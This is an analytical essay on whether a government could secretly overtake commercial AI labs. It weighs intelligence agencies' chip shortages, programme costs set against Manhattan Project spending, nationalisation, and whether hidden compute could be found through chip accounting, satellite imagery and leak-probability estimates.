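A chip shortage at US intelligence agencies makes a hidden government lead seem unlikely. In May 2026, US officials said that the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not properly test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because they had too few of the Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips those versions needed. The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy more, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. That is more than a tenth of the $78.1 billion that Congress provided for the main US intelligence budget for 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*.

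Money alone would not solve the problem quickly, because the new chips need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity, and classified data centres must be physically separate from ordinary ones. The agencies mostly run their classified AI on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon cannot simply convert a commercial building. While the administration waited for Congress, it redirected $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner.

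Both congressional intelligence committees took up AI that summer. In July, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill that it said would significantly increase funding for access to frontier models. The public text gave no amount, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts the spending details in a classified annex. Its 11 public sections on AI cover topics such as sharing threat information with AI developers, labelling AI output used to choose targets, and banning certain models, but none requires an agency to build a frontier model.

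These bills authorise spending, but Congress has to provide the money separately, and it had not finished the 2027 spending bills by early December. A stopgap law, due to expire on 11 December, kept most programmes at the previous year's level. The White House asked for exceptions, including $5 billion for missile defence and more than $20 billion for submarines, but Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) does not mention one for spy agencies' chips. Joe Courtney, a Democratic congressman, expected another stopgap to last into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. So there was no public sign that Congress had provided the $9 billion, although it could have put some of the money in classified accounts.

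Meanwhile, companies were openly building what the agencies lacked. In June, Amazon offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). A month later, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defence contractor Leidos announced plans for an AI cloud in secure data centres for intelligence and military users (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

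A hidden laboratory could have its own chips, and the officials who complained of a shortage might never have heard of it, just as few people in the Air Force knew about the F-117. But the White House approved the $9 billion, and people at that level would probably have known about a laboratory that had already overtaken OpenAI.

### The NSA as a customer

The NSA would be an obvious place for a secret AI programme. It has long employed many mathematicians, and VandeHei writes that some of its best tools have long been highly classified (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, 2026). Yet in April 2026 it was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. British intelligence also had access, through the UK's AI Security Institute.

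The Pentagon, which the NSA belongs to, declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, nonetheless authorised the NSA to keep using Mythos, partly because the model could run on older chips. In June, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos's successor after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

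In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. This is only weak evidence that the NSA lacks a better model of its own, since even an agency that had one would want to test what everyone else could use. The NSA's reliance on Mythos for its own work is stronger evidence, because an agency with something better would have had little reason to fight for a product from a company that its own department had blacklisted.

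The armed forces were also buying from the companies. In May, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight firms, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). US Cyber Command and the NSA set up a joint task force to get commercial models onto their most secret systems, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

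### Programmes with dramatic names

The Genesis Mission, one of two government initiatives that sound more like the hidden project, is public. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to use them to train AI for research. The government advertised the project and invited AI companies to take part.

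The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026, is a committee. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior Pentagon official and the head of the federal personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its work includes talking to consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that it is expected to deliver its findings within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role in managing them. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the announcement did not say what authority the committee would have.

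A public body's name is not evidence that the government is using it as cover for a secret one, especially when Trump had just told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence". A government could still use a public body that way.

### The models that companies keep to themselves

Better AI exists than the public can buy, and the best-documented examples are inside the companies that develop it. Companies usually use a new model internally for weeks or months while staff test it, train it to refuse harmful requests and make it cheaper to run. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. In early 2026, the leading companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*. The institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, complained that thousands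 of company employees could be using a model before the government had heard of it.

Companies also have commercial reasons to delay releasing models. If a model speeds up AI research, selling it helps competitors catch up. Delaney and Acharya expect the gap between internal and public models to widen for this reason, and think some important models may never go on sale. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, had not released any model when the institute wrote about it.

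The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 came from models like these. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, which helped decide what to disclose and when. According to VandeHei, at least three companies had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the underlying mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Officials asked them to pause this work, partly because they feared China would steal it, and the matter stayed secret for months.

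The companies appear to have found the new weaknesses before the NSA did. VandeHei reports that the news spooked the agency, which then issued a public warning sooner than even the companies expected. This suggests that the NSA was surprised. It might still have known about the weaknesses, since it had already known about differential cryptanalysis when it wanted IBM to keep quiet about that attack.

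VandeHei found that the government had a hidden role in AI, closer to a regulator's than a laboratory's. The NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. So the US government already has a form of privileged state access. An executive order from June 2026 also invites companies to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before other trusted partners get them. This early access does not mean the government has overtaken the companies.

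### How much the missing evidence counts

No public evidence shows a government laboratory ahead of the companies. How much that matters depends on how likely such a laboratory would be to leave traces. Let *p* be the probability that someone gives the hidden programme before looking for evidence, and *s* the chance that a real programme would leave no public trace. If nobody finds a trace, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the probability becomes

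$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)}$$

Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability that a government is secretly ahead. A programme on the scale of OpenAI's would need chips, electricity and well-known researchers, so perhaps it has a 30% chance of staying completely hidden. If that is the kind of programme they have in mind, finding no evidence of it lowers the probability to about 3%. A team of ten people with a clever algorithm might have a 95% chance of staying hidden, in which case finding no evidence lowers the probability only to about 9.5%. These inputs are invented, but the example shows why the lack of evidence counts heavily against a giant secret laboratory and hardly at all against a small secret discovery.

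Public budgets are weak evidence of whether a secret programme exists. The House committee complained that a "significant" amount of intelligence funding did not appear even in the budget documents sent to Congress, according to Federal News Network. The chip shortage and the NSA's reliance on Mythos are better evidence, because both would be odd if the government already had a better model.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the United States. China's government discloses much less about its intelligence agencies, so a lack of public evidence is a weaker reason to rule out a secret lead there. But a Chinese state laboratory would also need huge numbers of advanced chips, and in May 2026 the United States still barred exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China.

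Some people who believe governments are secretly ahead treat the lack of evidence as a sign of how well the programme is hidden. That makes the belief impossible to test, because they would also count a leak in its favour. It is better to decide in advance what evidence would support it. Examples include large shipments of AI chips with no known owner, many leading researchers leaving for jobs they can't discuss, spy agencies giving up company models while using more AI than before, and a cyberattack well beyond what any company's model could do.

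Unexplained foresight would be another good sign. In the 1970s, outsiders noticed that the Data Encryption Standard contained tables of numbers whose design nobody would explain, and some suspected a deliberate weakness. After Biham and Shamir published their attack, it became clear that the designers had chosen the tables to resist it. A government with a secret lead in AI might similarly reveal it, for example by abandoning an encryption method months before any company found a flaw in it. In 2026, the companies reported the weaknesses before the NSA issued its warning.

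## What it would cost to overtake the companies

A government that is behind the AI companies could still decide to overtake them, as the argument's fourth premise requires. Most governments probably could not afford to, and sceptics often say that none could. The United States could find the money, but it would have trouble turning it into a working programme before the companies had advanced further.

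### What a frontier programme has to buy

A frontier programme needs AI chips, data centres, electricity, and researchers who know how to train a frontier model. The spending continues after training, because every answer a model gives uses computing power. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's costs were about $9.7 billion in 2025. Computing for research and training cost $4.1 billion, and running the models for customers cost $2.7 billion. That leaves about $2.9 billion for everything else, including salaries.

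Customers paid Anthropic about $4.5 billion that year, which more than covered the cost of serving them. A secret programme would have no customers, so taxpayers would have to pay for everything, and the bill would keep rising. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as its total costs for 2025.

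### The Manhattan Project's share of today's economy

Crash programmes are usually compared with the Manhattan Project. It cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, about 15 times the first estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In its most expensive year, it accounted for 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP). US GDP is now about $31 trillion, so 0.4% would be about $124 billion a year.

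Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At that rate, they spend $124 billion, the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's share, roughly every two months.

This comparison overstates the government's task, because the four companies' spending also pays for ordinary cloud services, advertising systems and Amazon's delivery business. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10–15%. A government would have to outspend the leading developer, and OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A programme with $124 billion could spend two and a half times as much.

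US public budgets are also large. ExecutiveGov reports that military intelligence received $31 billion in 2026, on top of $78.1 billion for the main intelligence budget. The Pentagon's research and development budget was $144.9 billion, and it requested $210.4 billion for 2027, according to GovCIO's *FY27 Budget Maps Out Plans for Federal IT Modernization*. A rough guide for other countries is 0.4% of GDP, which is about $80 billion for China's $20 trillion economy, $16 billion for Britain's $4 trillion economy and $9 billion for Canada's $2.3 trillion economy.

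| Spending | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Capital investment by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | 720–740 |
| Pentagon research and development, 2026 | 145 |
| **0.4% of US GDP** | **124** |
| All US intelligence, 2026 | 109 |
| 0.4% of China's GDP | about 80 |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | 50 |
| Anthropic's compute, at its third-quarter rate | about 40 |
| 0.4% of Britain's GDP | about 16 |
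| 0.4% of Canada's GDP | about 9 |

On these figures, Canada could pay for about a quarter of Anthropic's computing for a year, and Britain for less than a third of OpenAI's. Either country could spend a larger share of its economy, but for Britain even 0.4% of GDP is about a sixth of what it spends on defence. China could match a leading American company's budget, although US export controls would limit the chips it could buy. The claim that "governments" must out-build the companies is therefore about the United States and perhaps China.

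Even the American sum might not be enough for long. OpenAI's spending on compute has been tripling each year and Anthropic's quadrupling. If both kept this up for another year, each would be spending at least $150 billion, and a government with a fixed $124 billion would be behind again. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last many years unless AI greatly speeds up the whole economy. But a new programme would need at least a year or two to start, and that is when the companies are most likely to keep growing this fast.

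### What the armed forces would lose

The US government has already publicly requested a large part of this money. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", much of it government-owned. The $46 billion is nearly as much as OpenAI's compute budget. A related plan would spend $29.5 billion to build secure data centres on several sites and fill them with AI supercomputers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*.

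Only part of the $46 billion could go towards training a frontier model, because it would also pay for regional computing centres near military commands and for portable computers in containers that troops could take into the field. The request mentions a "strategic training core", so the Pentagon may want to train some large models of its own. But its recent AI spending has been much smaller than the request. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. The government had committed $7.2 billion under them, less than Anthropic now spends on compute in a quarter. The paper's search would miss secret contracts and any that left AI out of the description.

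The $46 billion was also in political trouble. It was part of a $350 billion package that the administration wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. House Republicans offered $60 billion for defence, and the Senate did not vote on a plan before the midterm elections (Mesa 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*). White House budget director Russell Vought has since acknowledged that this route is probably closed and said the administration is looking at others (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*). The Senate Appropriations Committee wants to move nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular defence budget to fund programmes such as missile defence, drones and munitions (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*).

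An AI project would displace other spending in the same package, which included $53.6 billion for drones, $47 billion for munitions and $17.5 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield. These total $118 billion, slightly less than a Manhattan-sized AI programme would cost in one year. Cutting munitions would be especially painful because the war with Iran has left the United States short of them.

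The Pentagon's comptroller, Jay Hurst, said that the 2027 budget, which is 42% larger than the previous one, avoided the usual choice between buying new weapons and keeping existing forces ready (Department of War's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*). If Congress provides much less, the Pentagon will face that choice again.

A government that spent everything on building a better AI model could leave its military commanders with no money to use it. Lackey (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that military commands buy most of their AI software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance. The Iran war drained those accounts, and the Navy had to cut exercises and flight hours. Lackey's company sells AI planning software to the armed forces and would benefit from more funding.

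### Why more money would not bring quick results

A government with the money would still have to find the chips. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that the industry could not get enough compute to meet demand, even with record spending. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, including for computing infrastructure and energy. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

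Renting computing power is possible but expensive. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. A government with $124 billion could afford about eight such deals, if anyone had that much capacity to rent.

The US government could also use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put its chip orders ahead of other customers'. The Manhattan Project had a similar priority rating for scarce materials. But chips that went to the government would not be available to the companies whose models its own agencies use.

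*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) calculates that if the United States pooled the companies' chips and spent about $244 billion a year, it could assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. With these, it could train a model using about 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-4, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. Electricity may take longer to arrange than the chips, which would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average.

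Power plants of over three gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho think the government could avoid this delay by claiming the output of gas plants already due to open in 2027, or by taking power from existing plants near a data centre. But their estimate of the power needed looks low. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. At that ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 30 gigawatts. Berg and Ho assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, but two years of that would only halve the requirement, to about 15 gigawatts.

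When Berg and Ho made their estimate in July 2025, $244 billion a year would have been an extraordinary amount, but it is now a third of what four companies spend. They also acknowledge that money cannot remove every delay, since developers have to test new methods in smaller training runs before risking them in a very large one.

The Pentagon gets data centres more cheaply by letting private developers build them on military land. In March 2026 it chose the investment firm Carlyle and the data-centre company CyrusOne to build on sites in Texas and Utah. Mother Jones' *Trump's Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not explained where the sites' power would come from. The Texas site alone could need more power than the city of El Paso.

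### Hiring the researchers

A government's own pay rules would be a bigger obstacle to hiring researchers than the expense. Aschenbrenner imagined a core team of a few hundred researchers. Paying 300 people an invented average of $5 million each would cost $1.5 billion a year, or just over 1% of the $124 billion. But US rules limit most civil servants to roughly $200,000 a year. Mark Zuckerberg has offered top researchers enormous pay packages to join Meta, promised them as much computing power as any competitor has, and recruited some of them personally.

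Governments can get round the pay rules by hiring scientists through contractors. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory during the Manhattan Project, and contractors still run most of the US national laboratories. A contractor could pay much more than a government department, although Congress might object to paying scientists many times the president's salary. It would be harder to match the shares that researchers own in fast-growing companies, and secrecy would put off some people however much they were offered.

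Experience is scarcer than talent, because few people have trained a frontier model and nearly all of them work for companies. A government that hired enough of them would get ahead partly by slowing the companies down. The programme would have overtaken the commercial frontier, but the country's total AI capability would grow by less than the programme's own progress suggested.

### Taking over the companies

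Most of these obstacles shrink if the state takes over organisations that already have the chips, power and staff, because it would not need to build anything first. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American compute would give one project four or five times as much as the largest company had, and would bring forward the next big increase in scale by about a year.

The pooled chips would still be needed to serve the companies' customers, and Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion in May 2026. If officials moved those chips to a secret training run, businesses would lose a service they relied on and the project would lose the income. The gain from pooling them would also come only once, and after that the project would have to grow as quickly as several competing companies would have done.

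Nationalisation became a serious topic in 2026 after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes this as a dispute over who sets the limits. The argument for the government is that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. A company can reply that it is responsible for what it builds and should not have to remove its safeguards whenever an official asks.

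Supporters of state control can also cite the companies' own warnings. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because of the model's hacking abilities and gave it only to selected organisations. The Cairo Review argues that this concedes the main premise of the case for state control, that some models are too important to treat as ordinary products. But that premise doesn't show that the state should own the company, since a government can restrict the sale of a dangerous product, such as explosives, without owning the factory that makes it.

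A June 2026 dispute showed how hard even limited government control can be. The US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because officials believed they knew a way around its safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was narrow and did not justify such broad restrictions. Nobody had settled who should decide. Cloud companies had influence too, since Amazon reportedly raised the alarm.

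By mid-2026, some politicians were considering going further. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies, and the government already owned part of the chipmaker Intel. The Cairo Review nonetheless describes a full takeover as unlikely without a crisis. The government would have to compensate owners and resolve patent, liability and constitutional questions. The review instead predicts "soft nationalization", in which the companies stay private but accept security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in an emergency.

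China's government has more power over its companies, but it may gain less from taking them over because it can already direct them through licensing, data rules, public contracts and access to computing power. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalised Chinese laboratory might lose its best researchers and fall behind even with plenty of state-supplied chips. The same could happen in the United States, where researchers would find it easier to leave.

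### Buying a model and hiding the last steps

A government could avoid most of these costs by keeping only the final stages of the work secret. Most military technology is already developed this way. Lockheed built the F-117 with engines and flight controls adapted from other aircraft, and kept its shape and radar-absorbing materials secret. Similarly, an intelligence agency could buy a commercial model, train it further on intercepted messages, and connect it to secret databases and hacking tools.

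This would be far cheaper than building a frontier model. Even the $9 billion the White House approved for classified AI chips is only about 7% of a Manhattan Project-sized annual budget. The agency would also benefit from the hundreds of billions the companies spend, and could switch to a better model when one came out. It already knows how to protect its own data and methods.

The approach works best if AI resembles electricity, which armed forces had to combine with other technologies before it was much use to them. It works less well if future models can plan a cyberattack or design a weapon with little help, because a rival that stole the weights would then have most of what it needed. Some of the added software would be easy to copy too, since a few engineers can build useful tools around a model in months. An agency's intercepts would be much harder for a rival to get.

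The government would also depend on its supplier. The company could refuse some uses, as Anthropic did, though the government could reduce this risk by buying from several companies. The company might also sell the same underlying model to foreign customers. Export controls could reduce that risk, but they would also cut the sales that pay for the companies' research.

### Whether a cheaper lead is still a lead

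A customised model would outperform the best commercial models only on tasks that depend on the agency's own data, and even that lead could be brief. If adapting a model and installing it on a secure network took six months, companies might by then be selling a newer model that did the job better without the secret data. The agency would have to repeat the work with each new generation of models.

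Taking over the companies could give the state a general lead over anything the public could buy, but part of that lead would come from stopping the public from buying better models. If the government froze sales for a year while the merged companies kept working, it would end up a year ahead of the American market. A Chinese developer that started three months behind would also have kept working, and would fall a year behind only if the merger made American research much faster. Pooling chips might speed up research that much for a while, unless researchers left or the new organisation was badly run.

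A state can use the cheaper routes to get AI that its citizens can't buy, but it would have to outpace foreign rivals to gain a decisive strategic advantage. To do that, it has to speed up the whole national effort, which it could often do openly by building power lines or funding more research.

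## Whether a large AI programme can be kept secret

A government can support its AI industry openly, but the argument for a secret programme also depends on keeping rivals uninformed. A government might hide that the programme exists, how large it is, or how capable its models are, and it can sometimes hide one of these without the others. By 2026 it was widely known that OpenAI and Anthropic were building frontier models, and analysts had good estimates of their computing power. Yet for months the two companies did not disclose what their unreleased models could do to the internet's cryptography.

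Chip orders, construction sites and power lines can reveal a programme's existence and size, but a model's abilities leave almost no physical trace. To learn about them, a rival needs an inside source or has to wait until the government uses the model for something no known AI could do.

### Following the chips

No government can easily make frontier AI chips in secret. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that a factory for frontier chips is currently too large and complex to build covertly. A secret programme therefore has to get its chips from the same few suppliers as everyone else.

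Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who has AI chips. It starts with the revenue that Nvidia and other sellers report, then uses company disclosures, industry estimates and press reports to work out who bought the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use these estimates to calculate an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. They are interested in enforcing treaties, but the same calculation applies to a secret programme.

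Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, apparently counted in H100-equivalents, to the companies that owned them. Chinese owners held 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million, and smaller companies and unknown buyers held 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace most of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could not be much larger than that, even if one government had collected every missing chip.

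A secret programme with a million H100-equivalents would still be large. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, has about 1.5 million, and OpenAI had about 1.7 million in total at the end of 2025. The limit therefore rules out a hidden programme far larger than the leading companies, but not one more than half the size of OpenAI at that time. The limit is also a rough judgement about how many chips analysts could trace if they tried.

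A bigger weakness of chip accounting is that it tracks who owns chips, not who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, because they rent from cloud companies. If a government secretly rented 100,000 chips from Amazon, the estimates would still list them as Amazon's, and the number of missing chips would not change. Smuggled chips may also be listed under the wrong owner, because Epoch AI leaves them out of its estimate for China. The method is good at putting an upper limit on how many chips a government could secretly own, but much worse at doing so for chips it could use through a friendly company.

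### What shows from above

A programme that has obtained its chips must still house and power them. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). That is about as much as 100,000 American homes use. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, and the cooling equipment makes a data centre recognisable from a satellite.

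| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container, with nothing distinctive outside |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Resembles a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually recognisable |
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | The same, on a much larger scale | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |

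Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data centre becomes hard to hide at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside one looks odd. In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The test was very small, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

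They also assume at first that nobody is trying to hide the data centre. If a government is trying to, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity records might help, because a data centre uses power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A foreign government is unlikely to hand over its utilities' records, and those records would not show a site that runs on its own generators.

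A government could also hide the chips under water or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train models on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only at great cost and after long delays. Large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on repair, which is extremely hard under water and much easier underground. Satellites would be more likely to detect an underwater site during construction than after it is finished.

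The largest AI data centres take a little under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A rival that spots the construction could therefore have a year or more to respond before the government trains anything there.

Outsiders are also getting better at finding large AI data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI survey that had located 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. By September 2026, Epoch AI had covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites, and by late November it had covered 99 sites. One is a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, based partly on satellite images of its cooling equipment. In images from August, moving fans on some cooling towers appeared as coloured smears, so Epoch AI concluded that the building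 was in use.

But Huawei was not trying to hide the site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts find data centres largely through company announcements, news stories and social media, then use satellite images to estimate their size. Without an announcement, they might never look in the right place for a secret site. An intelligence agency can search more widely and recruit informants. Journalists also get information from people close to a project. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that news of DeepSeek's planned one-gigawatt site came from people familiar with the project, not from the company.

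### How many people can keep quiet

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the people who work on AI as one of the best sources of information about hidden projects, and satellite images as a supplement. Whistleblowing requires no new technology, but how much it reveals depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned those two things into a formula. Grimes wanted to show that hundreds of thousands of people could not have kept quiet about a faked Moon landing. If *N* people know a secret, and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in any one year, the chance that it comes out within *t* years is

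$$1 - e^{-t\,(1-(1-p)^N)}$$

The expression in the inner brackets, $(1-p)^N$, is the chance that all *N* people keep quiet for a year. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one of them talks, which Grimes treats as the yearly rate of exposure. Grimes's preferred value of *p* is about 4 in a million. One of the historical cases in the paper gives a value about 60 times higher, and the choice makes an enormous difference over five years:

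| People who know | Chance of exposure, *p* = 4 in a million | Chance of exposure, *p* = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 30% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% |

The paper's original formula gave wrong results for groups that shrink over time, because it let the total chance of exposure fall as people died, even though an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes (2016) soon fixed this in *Correction*, and the results for groups of constant size did not change. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses the same formula for constant groups. Oddly, that formula never puts the chance of exposure in a single year above 63%, however many people know the secret.

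The value of *p* is a more serious problem. Grimes estimated it from three secrets that came out: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, and bad forensic science at the FBI. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and calculated *p* from that. PRISM lasted about six years, and Grimes used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 as the number of people who knew, overcounting on purpose to give the secret-keepers the benefit of the doubt. Far fewer people probably knew, and if the true number was 1,000, *p* would be 30 times higher.

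Other problems could make the estimate of *p* too high. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen points out that a sample of exposed secrets omits those that nobody has exposed (Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*). Including GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography, which stayed secret for over 20 years, would have lowered *p*. Hagen also doubts that the three cases have enough in common to support a general estimate. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, while Edward Snowden took huge personal risks to reveal PRISM.

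It is also unclear whom to count in an AI programme. Electricians and builders would know about a large data centre without knowing what it was for. Perhaps only the researchers and a few officials would know how good the models were. If they numbered 300, Grimes's formula would give a five-year chance of exposure from under 1% to 30%. The common objection that someone would have talked is therefore weak against a programme that tells few people its full purpose. The building and its power supply are more likely to reveal such a programme.

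### Hidden from the public but not from Moscow

The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. Grimes's lower value of *p* implies a 63% chance that they would have exposed it within three years. Yet most Americans first heard of it when the United States bombed Hiroshima, and most of the workers had not known what they were making.

Counterintelligence agents on the Manhattan Project handled more than 1,500 leaks of classified information and about 100 suspected cases of espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943, agents investigated Protestant clergymen in the South whose sermons mentioned the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

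The Soviet Union did much better than the American public at discovering the atomic bomb project. The US Energy Department history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI) dates Moscow's first intelligence about a possible Anglo-American bomb to September 1941, almost a year before the Army set up the project. The source was probably John Cairncross, who worked for a British official with access to the discussions. In April 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that Britain and the United States had suddenly stopped publishing much about nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin to warn him.

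A similar silence about AI would reveal less, since companies already keep many of their best methods secret. A rival might learn more by noticing which well-known researchers had changed jobs and would not say what they were doing.

Soviet intelligence then got spies inside the bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, passed on details of the bomb's design. Another physicist, Theodore Hall, supplied material that helped confirm them, and an Army machinist, David Greenglass, also sent information. All three were at Los Alamos at the same time, and none knew the others were spying. Other spies worked on the project in Canada, and investigators never identified several sources. In the summer of 1944, a stranger dropped off a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York. Soviet officers wanted to recruit the visitor but never found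 out who it was.

Identifying a spy did not always help much. The FBI and Army intelligence identified Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the Manhattan Project, as a Soviet source, but he escaped punishment (Klehr and Haynes, *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*). Officials also thought their security was working, and the project's internal history, written in 1944, said that prompt action had prevented spies from passing on any substantial amount of information (Aftergood, 2014).

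The Manhattan Project stayed secret from Germany and Japan, whose scientists heard only rumours. The Soviet Union learned more because many educated people in Britain and the United States sympathised with communism. Most of its sources volunteered out of conviction, not for money, so better pay would not have stopped them. China has no comparable ideological following among American AI researchers, but its intelligence services may not need one if they can break into computers, bribe people or threaten their relatives.

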